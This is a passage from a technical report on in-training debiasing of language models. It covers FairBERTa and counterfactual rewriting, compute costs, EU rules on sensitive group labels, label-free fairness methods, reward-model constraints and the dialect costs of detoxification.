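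Llama also responded differently from BERT to the three training sets. All three caused similar forgetting and similar film-review results, though sentences without gendered words did only slightly more harm than the others. As in BERT, the swapped and published sentences had much the same effect, so the main finding held in both models.

These experiments trained models heavily. With 16 samples per update and up to 400 passes through 10,000 samples, a model could receive 250,000 updates from the same small dataset. Fatemi and colleagues' frozen model made nearly all its fairness gains in the first fifth of a shorter run. Liu and colleagues also used only one practical task, tested no model above about a billion weights and did not try freezing. Their results explain how a model forgets under heavy fine-tuning, but they do not show that every debiased model must forget as much. For example,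 Saito and colleagues' model with eight billion weights kept its knowledge and mathematics scores after fine-tuning to reduce bias.

A developer can avoid forgetting by debiasing with prompts, which leave the model's weights unchanged. *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing* (2024) compared prompts with fine-tuning, matched for how much bias they removed, and found that fine-tuning caused a larger loss of performance on the tasks tested.

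### Later training can undo the debiasing

Forgetting can remove the effects of debiasing as well as a model's grasp of grammar. Companies that download a debiased model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, which may overwrite what the debiasing changed. In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased BERT and then fine-tuned it on three ordinary datasets, two about whether one sentence follows from another and one about toxic comments. They varied the number of examples and the share that contained female words.

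In most cases the fine-tuned model was more biased than the debiased model it started from, with StereoSet scores of up to about 55. Smaller training sets brought back less bias. As long as the new data contained some bias, the debiased model's score was roughly the lowest the fine-tuned model could reach.

The researchers traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that relate words in a sentence to one another. Fine-tuning altered how strongly individual heads contributed to gender bias, even though every model started from the same debiased weights. The researchers then identified the heads that debiasing had improved and penalised changes to them during later fine-tuning, which brought the final model's score closer to the debiased model's. A penalty on change can preserve fairness if the model starts out debiased, but it obstructs debiasing when it keeps a model close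 to its biased original.

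## FairBERTa: pre-training on text whose demographic terms have been changed

Fine-tuning on debiasing sentences damages a language model's general ability mainly because those sentences are few and lack variety. A developer can avoid this by changing the demographic terms throughout the pre-training corpus and training the model on it from scratch, because the changed corpus keeps its variety. The usual objection is that this costs too much for a large model.

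The simplest way to change demographic terms in text is counterfactual data augmentation with a word list, such as the early list of 124 gendered word pairs that *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes.

In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Webster, Wang and colleagues pre-trained BERT Large (334 million weights) on text augmented in this way. In one test, the model rated how similar "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking" were to sentences such as "a nurse is walking". The correlation between its ratings and the real share of women in each job fell from 0.56 to 0.06. In a second test, where the model decided whom a pronoun refers to, a similar correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.25. In a third, the gender gap in recognising people's professions from their biographies did not shrink. The accuracy score fell by one point on the pronoun task and stayed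 the same on the other two.

### A rewriter trained on human examples

A word list ignores context, so Qian, Ross and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting (*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, 2022). (This is a different team from the one that devised the word-pair penalty.) They first built PANDA, a dataset of 98,583 short texts, each paired with a human rewrite, which took 524 crowdworkers five months. One worker marked the words that revealed a person's gender, race or age, a second recorded which group each word indicated, and a third moved the person to a different group while changing as little else as possible. About 70 per cent of the rewrites changed gender, about 15 per cent changed race and about 15 per cent changed age.

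The team then fine-tuned BART, a language model with 406 million weights, on these pairs. This took about four hours on eight graphics processors. The resulting rewriter takes as input a passage, one word from it and a target group.

One of their examples is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". A word-list program replaces "she" with "he" and "her" with "him":

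1. "She" correctly becomes "he".
2. The first "her" shows possession and should become "his", but the program writes "him friends cheek".
3. The last "her" probably refers to the friend. The program changes it to "him", so the friend becomes a man too.

Given the word "she" and the target "man", the learned rewriter produced "He bent over to kiss his friends cheek before sliding in next to her".

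This example makes the learned rewriter look somewhat better than it is, because a program that labels parts of speech can also tell the two uses of "her" apart. *It's All in the Name* describes one that correctly turns "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". Across a larger test set, the learned rewriter's output differed from the human version by an average of 5.2 word edits, compared with 7.9 and 9.3 for two rule-based programs.

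### Errors in the rewritten text

Some errors come from grammar and double meanings. Replacing "he" with "they" without changing the verb form produces phrases like "they already is thinking". A word list that treats "white" as a race can turn "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt".

Names are harder to swap because they have no natural counterparts. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) had to match male and female names arbitrarily. If the program leaves names unchanged, they can clash with the new pronouns. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of the 500 word-swapped sentences checked (4.4 per cent) were wrong. Most of these had a mismatched pronoun, such as "she" for the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia.

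The learned rewriter can produce fluent text that is false. For example, it turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor. Two experts checked each of 300 PANDA examples, and at least one of them found a changed fact in 44.7 per cent of the examples and an incomplete or incorrect rewrite in 25.7 per cent. Qian and colleagues accept invented facts as part of the method, but warn that the method does not suit tasks that depend on real people's identities. The rewriter also weakens all associations with a group, including harmless ones.

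Many attributes have more than two categories. PANDA has three for gender, six for race and five for age, so writing out every combination would produce 90 versions of a sentence. The team instead picked one new group at random. But groups are not interchangeable, and some human rewrites turned "white supremacy" into "cherokee supremacy". The team removed 43 examples that created new slurs or cast historically oppressed groups as oppressors.

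Even grammatical swaps can produce text unlike what the model normally reads. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to rephrase swapped sentences with more context. It then discarded the sentences that the model being debiased was most uncertain about. In fine-tuning experiments on five models with up to about a billion weights, this method reduced bias more than plain swapping and better preserved language ability.

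### FairBERTa compared with RoBERTa

To train FairBERTa, Qian and colleagues ran their rewriter over RoBERTa's 160-gigabyte corpus, choosing one demographic word to change in each passage of 256 tokens. The new passages replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size and training needed no more computation than usual. Training still took about three days on 256 GPUs.

"Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP" repeats the experiment on a 16-gigabyte part of the corpus, training both FairBERTa and an ordinary RoBERTa. This smaller comparison is better controlled than the full-corpus one, which uses the published RoBERTa as its baseline.

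| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender: CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race: HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race: CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age: HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age: CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
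| Word and sentence association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| GLUE average | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

The HolisticBias score is the percentage of pairs of descriptive terms that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. The association test score is the percentage of tests that detect a significant bias. Lower is better for both. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model rates the more stereotyped version as more likely, so 50 is ideal.

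FairBERTa did better in 10 of the 14 bias comparisons, worse in 3 and the same in 1. Gender bias fell on every measure, but the results for race and age were mixed. The team suggests that age is difficult because writers express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

Average utility did not fall, but in the smaller comparison a gain of 3.0 points on grammar offset losses of 1.3 on film reviews and 1.5 on sentence similarity. Without the grammar test, FairBERTa's average would have been about half a point below RoBERTa's. The team pre-trained only one model for each setting, so differences this small may be due to chance. Rewriting also puts at risk knowledge such as the fact that Victoria was a queen, which GLUE does not test. Still, the result is far better than the 6.3-point loss when Fatemi and colleagues trained all of RoBERTa's weights further on narrow text.

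Fine-tuning on rewritten examples gave some of the benefit without new pre-training. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned both models on rewritten GLUE training examples, then counted how often a model's answer changed when the rewriter changed the demographic terms in a test item. After ordinary fine-tuning, the full-corpus RoBERTa changed 4.66 per cent of its answers and FairBERTa 3.57 per cent. After fine-tuning on rewritten examples, RoBERTa changed 3.23 per cent and FairBERTa 3.19 per cent. These runs took between 5 and 45 minutes each and lowered RoBERTa's GLUE average by 0.4 points. Among models pre-trained on the smaller corpus, FairBERTa still changed fewer answers than RoBERTa after this fine-tuning, 3.39 against 4.08 per cent.

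Trhlik and colleagues repeated both kinds of pre-training on a small BERT-like model with a corpus of 100 million words. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term enlarged the corpus by about 59 per cent, but they kept the number of training steps the same. The model learned some grammar more slowly at first, but its final performance was close to the original's and it was less biased. When they duplicated random sentences instead, performance fell by the same amount and bias barely changed. It therefore seems that the repetition lowered performance and the swapped words reduced bias. Qian and colleagues' rewriter, which changed 84.9 per cent of passages, reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

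### Computing costs for a large model

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* that methods based on counterfactual augmentation are expensive and hard to scale to larger models. A rough calculation helps to test this claim, using a model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, about the amount that Trhlik and colleagues give for Llama 3.

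Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so the ordinary run needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

If each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, the run takes 500,000 processor-hours and costs about $1 million at an assumed $2 per processor-hour.

A rewriter of the size that Qian and colleagues used needs about 2 operations per weight per token, because part of the network processes the original passage and the rest generates the new one. The estimate assumes that the rewriter runs at a tenth of the training speed, because generating one token at a time is less efficient than training. The last two rows show the extra training if the developer keeps the original text and adds changed copies of 20 or 59 per cent of it. The 59 per cent figure comes from Trhlik and colleagues' corpus, which contains a lot of dialogue. The 20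 per cent figure is a guess for a web corpus that also includes computer code and mathematics.

| Task | Operations | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 |
| Rewriting the whole corpus | 1.2 × 10²² | 85,000 |
| Extra training on copies, 20% of text | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100,000 |
| Extra training on copies, 59% of text | 4.2 × 10²³ | 295,000 |

Replacing the original passages, as for FairBERTa, would therefore add about 17 per cent to the compute needed for pre-training. Keeping both versions would add between 37 and 76 per cent, including rewriting the whole corpus. Using a word list would take almost no compute but would produce more mistakes.

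A larger rewriter needs more compute. A model like Llama-3-8B uses all its weights both to read and to write, so rewriting the whole corpus with it would take 4.8 × 10²³ operations, two thirds as many as pre-training. A rewriter with 70 billion weights would need almost six times as many operations as pre-training.

If a company is about to pre-train a model anyway, the extra compute for a small rewriter is unlikely to decide whether it uses this method. The method is much harder to justify for an existing model, because the developer would have to repeat the whole pre-training run. Researchers would also have to repeat the run for each rewriting rule they test. Testing five rules at full scale would take 2.5 million processor-hours, not counting the rewriting itself. Testing on smaller models takes less compute, but the results may not carry over to full-size ones.

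The amount of human labour is fixed, because the PANDA rewriter can process any amount of text. But the rewriter covers only English and uses US census categories for race, so other languages and societies would need new examples. *FairFlow* (2024) proposes a way to train a rewriter without human-written pairs or word lists.

The number of errors grows with the size of the corpus. If a program changed 20 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens and 4.4 per cent of the changed text were wrong, the model would train on about 130 billion tokens of faulty text.

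### Memory for fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model

Fine-tuning uses much less text than pre-training, but fine-tuning every weight of a large model still takes a lot of memory. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the optimiser's running averages. For 70 billion weights, that is about 1,120 gigabytes, which requires at least 14 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

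If the developer freezes the model and trains small added modules, the frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. Modules with 0.5 per cent as many weights need another 5.6 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The total of about 146 gigabytes fits on two processors. Storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each would reduce the total to about 41 gigabytes, which fits on one. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training must also store, whose size depends on the length and number of texts in each batch.

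Freezing layers saves less computation than memory. The program still has to run the text through the whole model and send the error signal back through the frozen layers, which takes about 4 operations per weight per token instead of 6. Because freezing reduces the memory needed, memory is a serious obstacle for a small organisation only in full fine-tuning, not in fine-tuning generally.

### Tests on larger models

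Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested a less compute-intensive approach on models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. Starting from a saved copy of each model, they repeated the last 7 per cent of pre-training, about 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also tried repeating the last 21 per cent.

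Gender bias fell in every model, and scores on a test of text prediction changed little. The largest model even began to favour pronouns that contradicted job stereotypes, a sign of over-correction. This is unsurprising because the changes went in only one direction. For the eight-billion-weight model in the estimate above, repeating 7 per cent of training would take 35,000 processor-hours, and rewriting the text with the small rewriter would take about 6,000 more.

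Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead worked near the beginning of pre-training, using versions of the open model OLMo 2 with one and seven billion weights. They selected professions for which the model showed a gender bias and switched the stereotyped pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. After 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, both were less biased than copies trained on the original text. The team measured bias at the end of these short runs, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would last through the rest of training.

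These results complicate the conclusion of *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. In the smaller OLMo 2 model, bias rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training and then stayed fairly stable. But the later text was presumably skewed in similar ways, which would help to keep the bias in place. Biderman and colleagues reduced the bias near the end of the run by changing the later text, so later training can still weaken a bias that a model learns early.

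Filtering whole documents has been less reliable than changing words. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compared 25 data mixtures in billion-parameter models. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender bias on two benchmarks, but raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the 10 per cent of documents that a classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs bias score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias in their small model but slightly worsened its performance.

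A developer can also keep a problematic passage and label it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special marker into unsafe text so that the model learns to distinguish it and the developer can steer the model's answers away from it. The method targets harmful content in general, and it is uncertain how well it works against demographic stereotypes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for harmful content, sexual material and personal data, but these do not balance how the remaining text portrays different groups.

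No published test of demographic rewriting in pre-training appears to have used a model with more than about seven billion weights, and the tests at that size changed only part of the text. This does not show that the method is infeasible for larger models, because companies may have tried it without publishing the results, or may have preferred to adjust finished models because that is cheaper. If the rewriter stays the same size, the relative cost of rewriting also falls as the main model grows. For a model with 70 billion weights and the same corpus, rewriting would add about 2 per cent to the cost of pre-training.

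## Debiasing without reliable group labels: measurement error, European law and label-free methods

The Adult income records have columns for sex and race, so a developer can calculate a fairness penalty directly from them, but a corpus of web text has no such columns. How much this hinders debiasing depends on whose group labels the method requires.

### Writers, subjects and people affected

A group label can record who wrote a text, whom the text is about, or whom a decision affects, and these may be three different people. For example, an article by a male journalist about a female surgeon could help train a chat model that later gives careers advice to a teenage boy.

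| Label | Usual source | In-training methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Self-description, such as a user's profile | Adversaries that stop a text classifier from relying on its authors' age, sex or race |
| Subject | Words in the text, such as "she" or "Muslim" | Word-pair penalties, word swaps, fairness penalties for toxicity classifiers |
| Person affected | Forms and official records | Demographic parity and equalised odds for loans, hiring or medical decisions |

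The subject's group is the easiest to find in a web corpus, because the words often reveal it. But the words don't help when the bias is that a model gives some groups worse answers. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune medical models that write reports on chest X-rays, and notes that definitions of fairness based on demographic words do not fit this task. The reports may never mention race and still contain more mistakes for patients of some races than for others. The developer needs to know each patient's group to detect this difference.

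Some methods replace individual labels with someone's judgement of what is biased. The compiler of a word list decides that "actress" is the counterpart of "actor". For preference pairs, an annotator decides which of two answers to the same question is less stereotyped. These judgements can be wrong too. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, warn that prejudiced annotators and unrepresentative samples can skew preference data.

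### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Take two groups of equal size, A and B, and a bank that approves 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B. A program guesses each applicant's group and gets a random 15 per cent of each group wrong. The people it records as A are then 85 per cent A and 15 per cent B, so the recorded approval rates are:

- A: 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 57 per cent
- B: 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 60 = 43 per cent

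The real gap of 20 points appears as 14. In general, a random error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e.

Random errors of this kind do limited harm to debiasing. If training closes the recorded gap completely, it also closes the real one. If the developer allows a recorded gap of 5 points, the real gap can be 7.1. A developer who knows e can correct for that, but the correction magnifies sampling error, so an equally precise estimate needs about twice as many examples.

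The distortion is greater when one group is small. If group B makes up a tenth of applicants and the program correctly classifies 90 per cent of people in each group, half of those it records as B belong to A. A 20-point gap then appears as just under 10 points.

Errors that depend on the outcome can hide a gap completely. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and the bank approves 60 in A and 40 in B. If the program misclassifies 20 rejected members of B as members of A, it records 60 approvals among 120 people in A and 40 among 80 people in B. Both approval rates are then 50 per cent, so the 20-point gap disappears even though the program classifies 90 per cent of applicants correctly. This could happen if the information the program uses to infer group membership, such as an address, also influences the bank's decision.

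### Where labels come from

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which practitioners in companies and public bodies name fairness without demographic data as an important unsolved problem. It also quotes US lending rules that generally forbid creditors from asking about race, religion or sex, except to test compliance with fair-lending law.

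Asking people directly gives the most trustworthy labels, but few people answer. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) note in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP* that only a small share of users disclose such attributes publicly. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) also describes these attributes as normally unavailable, although its experiments rely on self-identified ones.

The alternative is to infer the group from other information. Lahoti and colleagues trained a simple linear model to guess race and sex from the remaining columns of three datasets:

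| Dataset | Race guessed correctly | Sex guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 90% | 84% |
| LSAC (law school admissions) | 94% | 58% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 61% | 78% |

Always guessing "white" would be nearly as accurate as the model, because about 85 per cent of the people in Adult are white. The model also used the true outcome to predict people's groups, which makes its errors depend on the outcome. If it links high income with being a man, it will label too few high earners as women and exaggerate the income gap.

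Language models are a newer source of inferred labels. Xian, Wan and Zhao asked GPT-4o for the probability that a person belonged to each group, and Choi and colleagues propose that a language model could infer group labels from a user's prompt. In one of their examples, the user asks whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, and the names reveal the subjects' sex. If a user just asks for help with algebra, the model could only guess the user's group from the topic or the writing style.

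Such guesses may rest on stereotypes. If the model labels everyone who asks an engineering question as a man, the developer cannot see how well the system serves the women who ask them. This can happen even when average accuracy is high, so the developer would have to compare the guesses with self-reported groups in a sample of each kind of question.

### How many labelled people a developer needs

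To estimate a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs up to

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, or 385 people per group.

Checking two sexes takes 770 people, 385 for each. If the developer combines two sexes with five racial groups, four age bands and three religious categories, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 groups, and checking them all takes 46,200 people. Even then, about six of the 120 estimates would be wrong by more than 5 points.

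This total assumes that the developer can recruit exactly 385 people from each group. If the smallest group makes up 0.1 per cent of users, a random sample would need about 385,000 people to include 385 of its members.

Choi and colleagues reduce the computation for many groups by comparing each group with a single reference group instead of comparing every pair. For 120 groups, this takes 119 comparisons instead of 7,140. However, two groups that are each within 5 points of the reference can be up to 10 points apart. The method also doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, because its fairness guarantee still includes an error term that depends on the size of the smallest group. Halving that term takes four times as many examples from that group.

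### European law on sensitive labels

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include data revealing race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. They also include genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can record them without an Article 9 exception, though the GDPR's other rules still apply. Because the article covers data "revealing" someone's race, it probably also covers a guess at their race based on their name.

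Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception for correcting bias, but it covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. The developer of a general chat model could not rely on it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a wider exception in Article 4a. This also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and both developers and users of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Outside the original high-risk category, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Six conditions apply to everyone:

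- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
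- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The exception for providers and users outside the original category does not require them to look for bias. The duties for high-risk systems, which include examining data for bias, will apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exception already applies, so that companies can prepare.

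The wider scope was controversial. In January 2026, the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the processing strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly. The final text uses the phrase "strictly necessary" in both parts of the exception. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, still criticises the Omnibus for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. The newly covered organisations face the same listed conditions as high-risk providers, so the increased risk comes mainly from the larger number of organisations that may now hold such data.

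The duty to delete the data favours in-training methods over group-specific thresholds, which need labels for every decision. But the first condition also limits in-training methods, because a developer is not allowed to collect sensitive labels if word swaps or a label-free method would correct the bias effectively. The ban on access by other parties could also rule out some arrangements in which an outside organisation holds the labels.

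Web corpora raise a separate legal problem because they contain sensitive data that nobody set out to collect. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that, on a strict reading, Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the European Commission has proposed a further legal ground for processing sensitive data that developers cannot feasibly remove. This proposal concerns data already in the corpus rather than labels that a developer adds, and the July regulation did not amend the GDPR.

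### Adversaries trained on a few labelled examples

In ordinary adversarial debiasing, every training example needs both a correct answer and a group label. Han and colleagues separated the two requirements. Their model learns its task from one set of examples and the adversary learns from another:

total loss = task loss on set 1 − λ × adversary's loss on set 2

The sets can overlap or be entirely different, so the developer needs group labels only for the second.

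They tested this on a classifier that judges whether a tweet is happy or sad, training three layers on top of a frozen language model. Half of the 100,000 training tweets resembled African American English and half Standard American English. This label is named "race" in the dataset, but it records the style of the tweet, not how the author describes their own race. To create a bias, the researchers made 80 per cent of the tweets resembling African American English happy and 80 per cent of those resembling Standard American English sad.

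They then hid most of the group labels. With labels for 10 per cent of the tweets, the trade-off between accuracy and equal true positive rates was about the same as with all of them. With 1 per cent, or 1,000 tweets, debiasing still worked, but accuracy was lower for the same gap in true positive rates.

In a second test, on hate speech, the label was the author's age. Using only 0.1 per cent of the labels, about 31 tweets, gave a trade-off close to that of the full set. An adversary can hardly learn much about age from so few tweets, so it may have helped mainly by disturbing the training at random. A control run with shuffled ages would show whether this is so.

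The happy-or-sad classifier had a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap when the adversary learned race from another dataset, the hate-speech tweets, than when it used 1 per cent of the race labels from the classifier's own dataset. Some versions still halved the gap with accuracy close to the original.

The method relies on the labelled people resembling the unlabelled ones. Han and colleagues hid labels at random, which guarantees this, but people who disclose their age or race online may write differently from those who do not. Adversarial training would then remove the clues that reveal these attributes in the first group's writing but leave those that reveal them in the second's. The adversary can also miss remaining information. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) notes that a separately trained model can generally still detect the attribute after adversarial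 debiasing.

### Protecting the examples with the highest loss

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use no group labels at all. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group can have a high loss without affecting the average much. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss on the worst plausible mix of examples. In practice, the model minimises the average of

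max(loss − η, 0)²

where η is a threshold. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 0.9 has no influence. One with a loss of 3 pulls on the model four times as hard as one with a loss of 1.5, because the pull is proportional to the excess over η.

The developer must assume a minimum size for the smallest group, such as 10 per cent of users. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the average loss of any group that size or larger, so lowering it limits the average loss of every such group. The smaller the assumed group, the more extreme the mixes the method must allow for, and the less informative the limit may be about any real group.

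Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on autocomplete, using simple language models that predict each word from the previous one. They trained the models on 366,361 tweets with varying shares of African American English, then asked 1,000 crowdworkers to retype tweets with the models' help. From the crowdworkers' answers, they simulated how many users of each dialect would stay with the system over time. For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English. The crowdworkers copied assigned tweets, so the result may not hold for people writing in their own dialect.

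A high loss can be a sign of either a neglected group or bad data. In the phone keyboard example from the beginning, the model gives "he" a probability of 8 per cent and "she" 2 per cent. The losses are 2.5 and 3.9, so the method would give more weight to the sentence about a female doctor. It would give still more to misspellings, spam and random strings of characters, which could easily take up most of the extra weight in a web corpus.

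Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately create examples that look like a neglected minority. The method can also favour a group that is already well served, if some of its members have very high losses. They consider it unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

### An adversary that finds groups of errors

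Lahoti and colleagues tried to keep training from focusing on individual outliers. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, uses a second model that takes each person's details and correct answer, and gives more weight to people for whom it predicts the main model will do badly. In their experiments this second model is linear, so it can single out people only by a simple pattern, such as low education combined with a high income, and a single odd record has little effect.

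The aim is to improve results for the worst-off group, without necessarily equalising the groups. Lahoti and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They compared ordinary training, worst-case optimisation tuned for the best overall AUC, and their own reweighting, and averaged the results over ten runs:

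| Dataset and method | Everyone | Worst-off group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Adult, worst-case | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
| Adult, reweighting | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| LSAC, ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| LSAC, worst-case | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| LSAC, reweighting | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
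| COMPAS, worst-case | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| COMPAS, reweighting | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |

On Adult and LSAC, reweighting helped the worst-off group and improved the overall score, so debiasing did not reduce utility. A fairness penalty that used the group labels did much worse on Adult. It narrowed the gap in false positive rates, but the overall AUC fell to 0.847 and the worst-off group's to 0.835, below the score from ordinary training. But the same penalty slightly outperformed reweighting on LSAC.

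On COMPAS, the AUC for the worst-off group fell by 0.016, more than the gain of 0.014 on Adult, although Lahoti and colleagues describe the change as not notable. Their explanations are that the second model cannot find the groups, because the other columns contain little information about race, and that the reoffending labels are unreliable. If a record wrongly says that someone reoffended, the main model's correct prediction counts as an error, and the method gives that record more weight. When they corrupted labels in Adult, both label-free methods got worse, and worst-case optimisation deteriorated sharply once more than 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

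Lahoti and colleagues could tell which groups their method helped only because the datasets recorded race and sex, which they kept out of training and used for testing. They acknowledge that evaluation is difficult in real applications without such data. So a developer can train without group labels but still needs a labelled test set to find out whether the worst-off group gained, as it did on Adult, or lost, as it did on COMPAS.

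### Fairness constraints on a reward model

The developer of a chat model can limit the need for group labels to one stage of training. Choi and colleagues apply the constraint to the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Each preference pair in the reward model's training data needs a group label, which can come from annotators, a classifier or a language model, but the pre-training corpus needs no group labels.

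The reward model learns to rank the answer that people preferred above the one they rejected. Under the demographic parity constraint, its average probability of doing so must be about the same for every group. The algorithm adjusts the fairness weight during training and averages the models from successive rounds to counter cycling. Choi and colleagues prove that fairness in the reward model carries over to the language model trained with it. They report less bias in several language models, with answers of the same or better quality.

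They also tested the method on US employment records. It reduced the demographic parity gap from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points, and its accuracy was 88.9 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A post-processing method left a gap of 2.6 points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Given that margin, and because group-specific thresholds can in principle equalise selection rates exactly, the result does not establish that training works better than thresholds.

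For language models, the constraint has a more basic weakness, because it measures agreement with the annotators. If the annotators preferred stereotyped answers about every group, a reward model that learned this preference equally well for all groups would satisfy demographic parity. A language model trained with that reward model would produce stereotypes about every group, even if all the group labels were correct.

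## Detoxified language models: worse performance on minority dialects

Detoxification makes a language model less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. Developers often do this by training the model further on harmless text or by removing toxic documents from its training data. Both methods change the gradient updates, so they count as in-training debiasing when the aim is to protect the groups that toxic text attacks. They don't need group labels, only judgements of which texts are toxic. But if those judgements are biased, the model can become less useful to the people the method is meant to protect.

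The best-studied case is African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "She at home" is a correct sentence. Researchers compare it with mainstream English, also called standard or white-aligned English.

### Perplexity on two dialects

Researchers calculate perplexity from the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text. If a model gives the three words of "She at home" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. If detoxification halves each probability, the perplexity doubles to 8.

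Two studies first measured this cost in detail. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, detoxified the medium-sized GPT-2 using online comments people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. Both teams tested PPLM and output filtering. Xu's team also tested further training and GeDi, and Welbl's team also tested corpus filtering.

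| Method | How it works | Changes the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the finished model on non-toxic comments | Yes |
| Corpus filtering | Trains a new model without the documents that a classifier scores as toxic | Yes |
| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust internal representations during decoding | No |
| GeDi | Combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller, specially trained model | No |
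| Output filtering | Generates several continuations and picks one with a low toxicity score | No |

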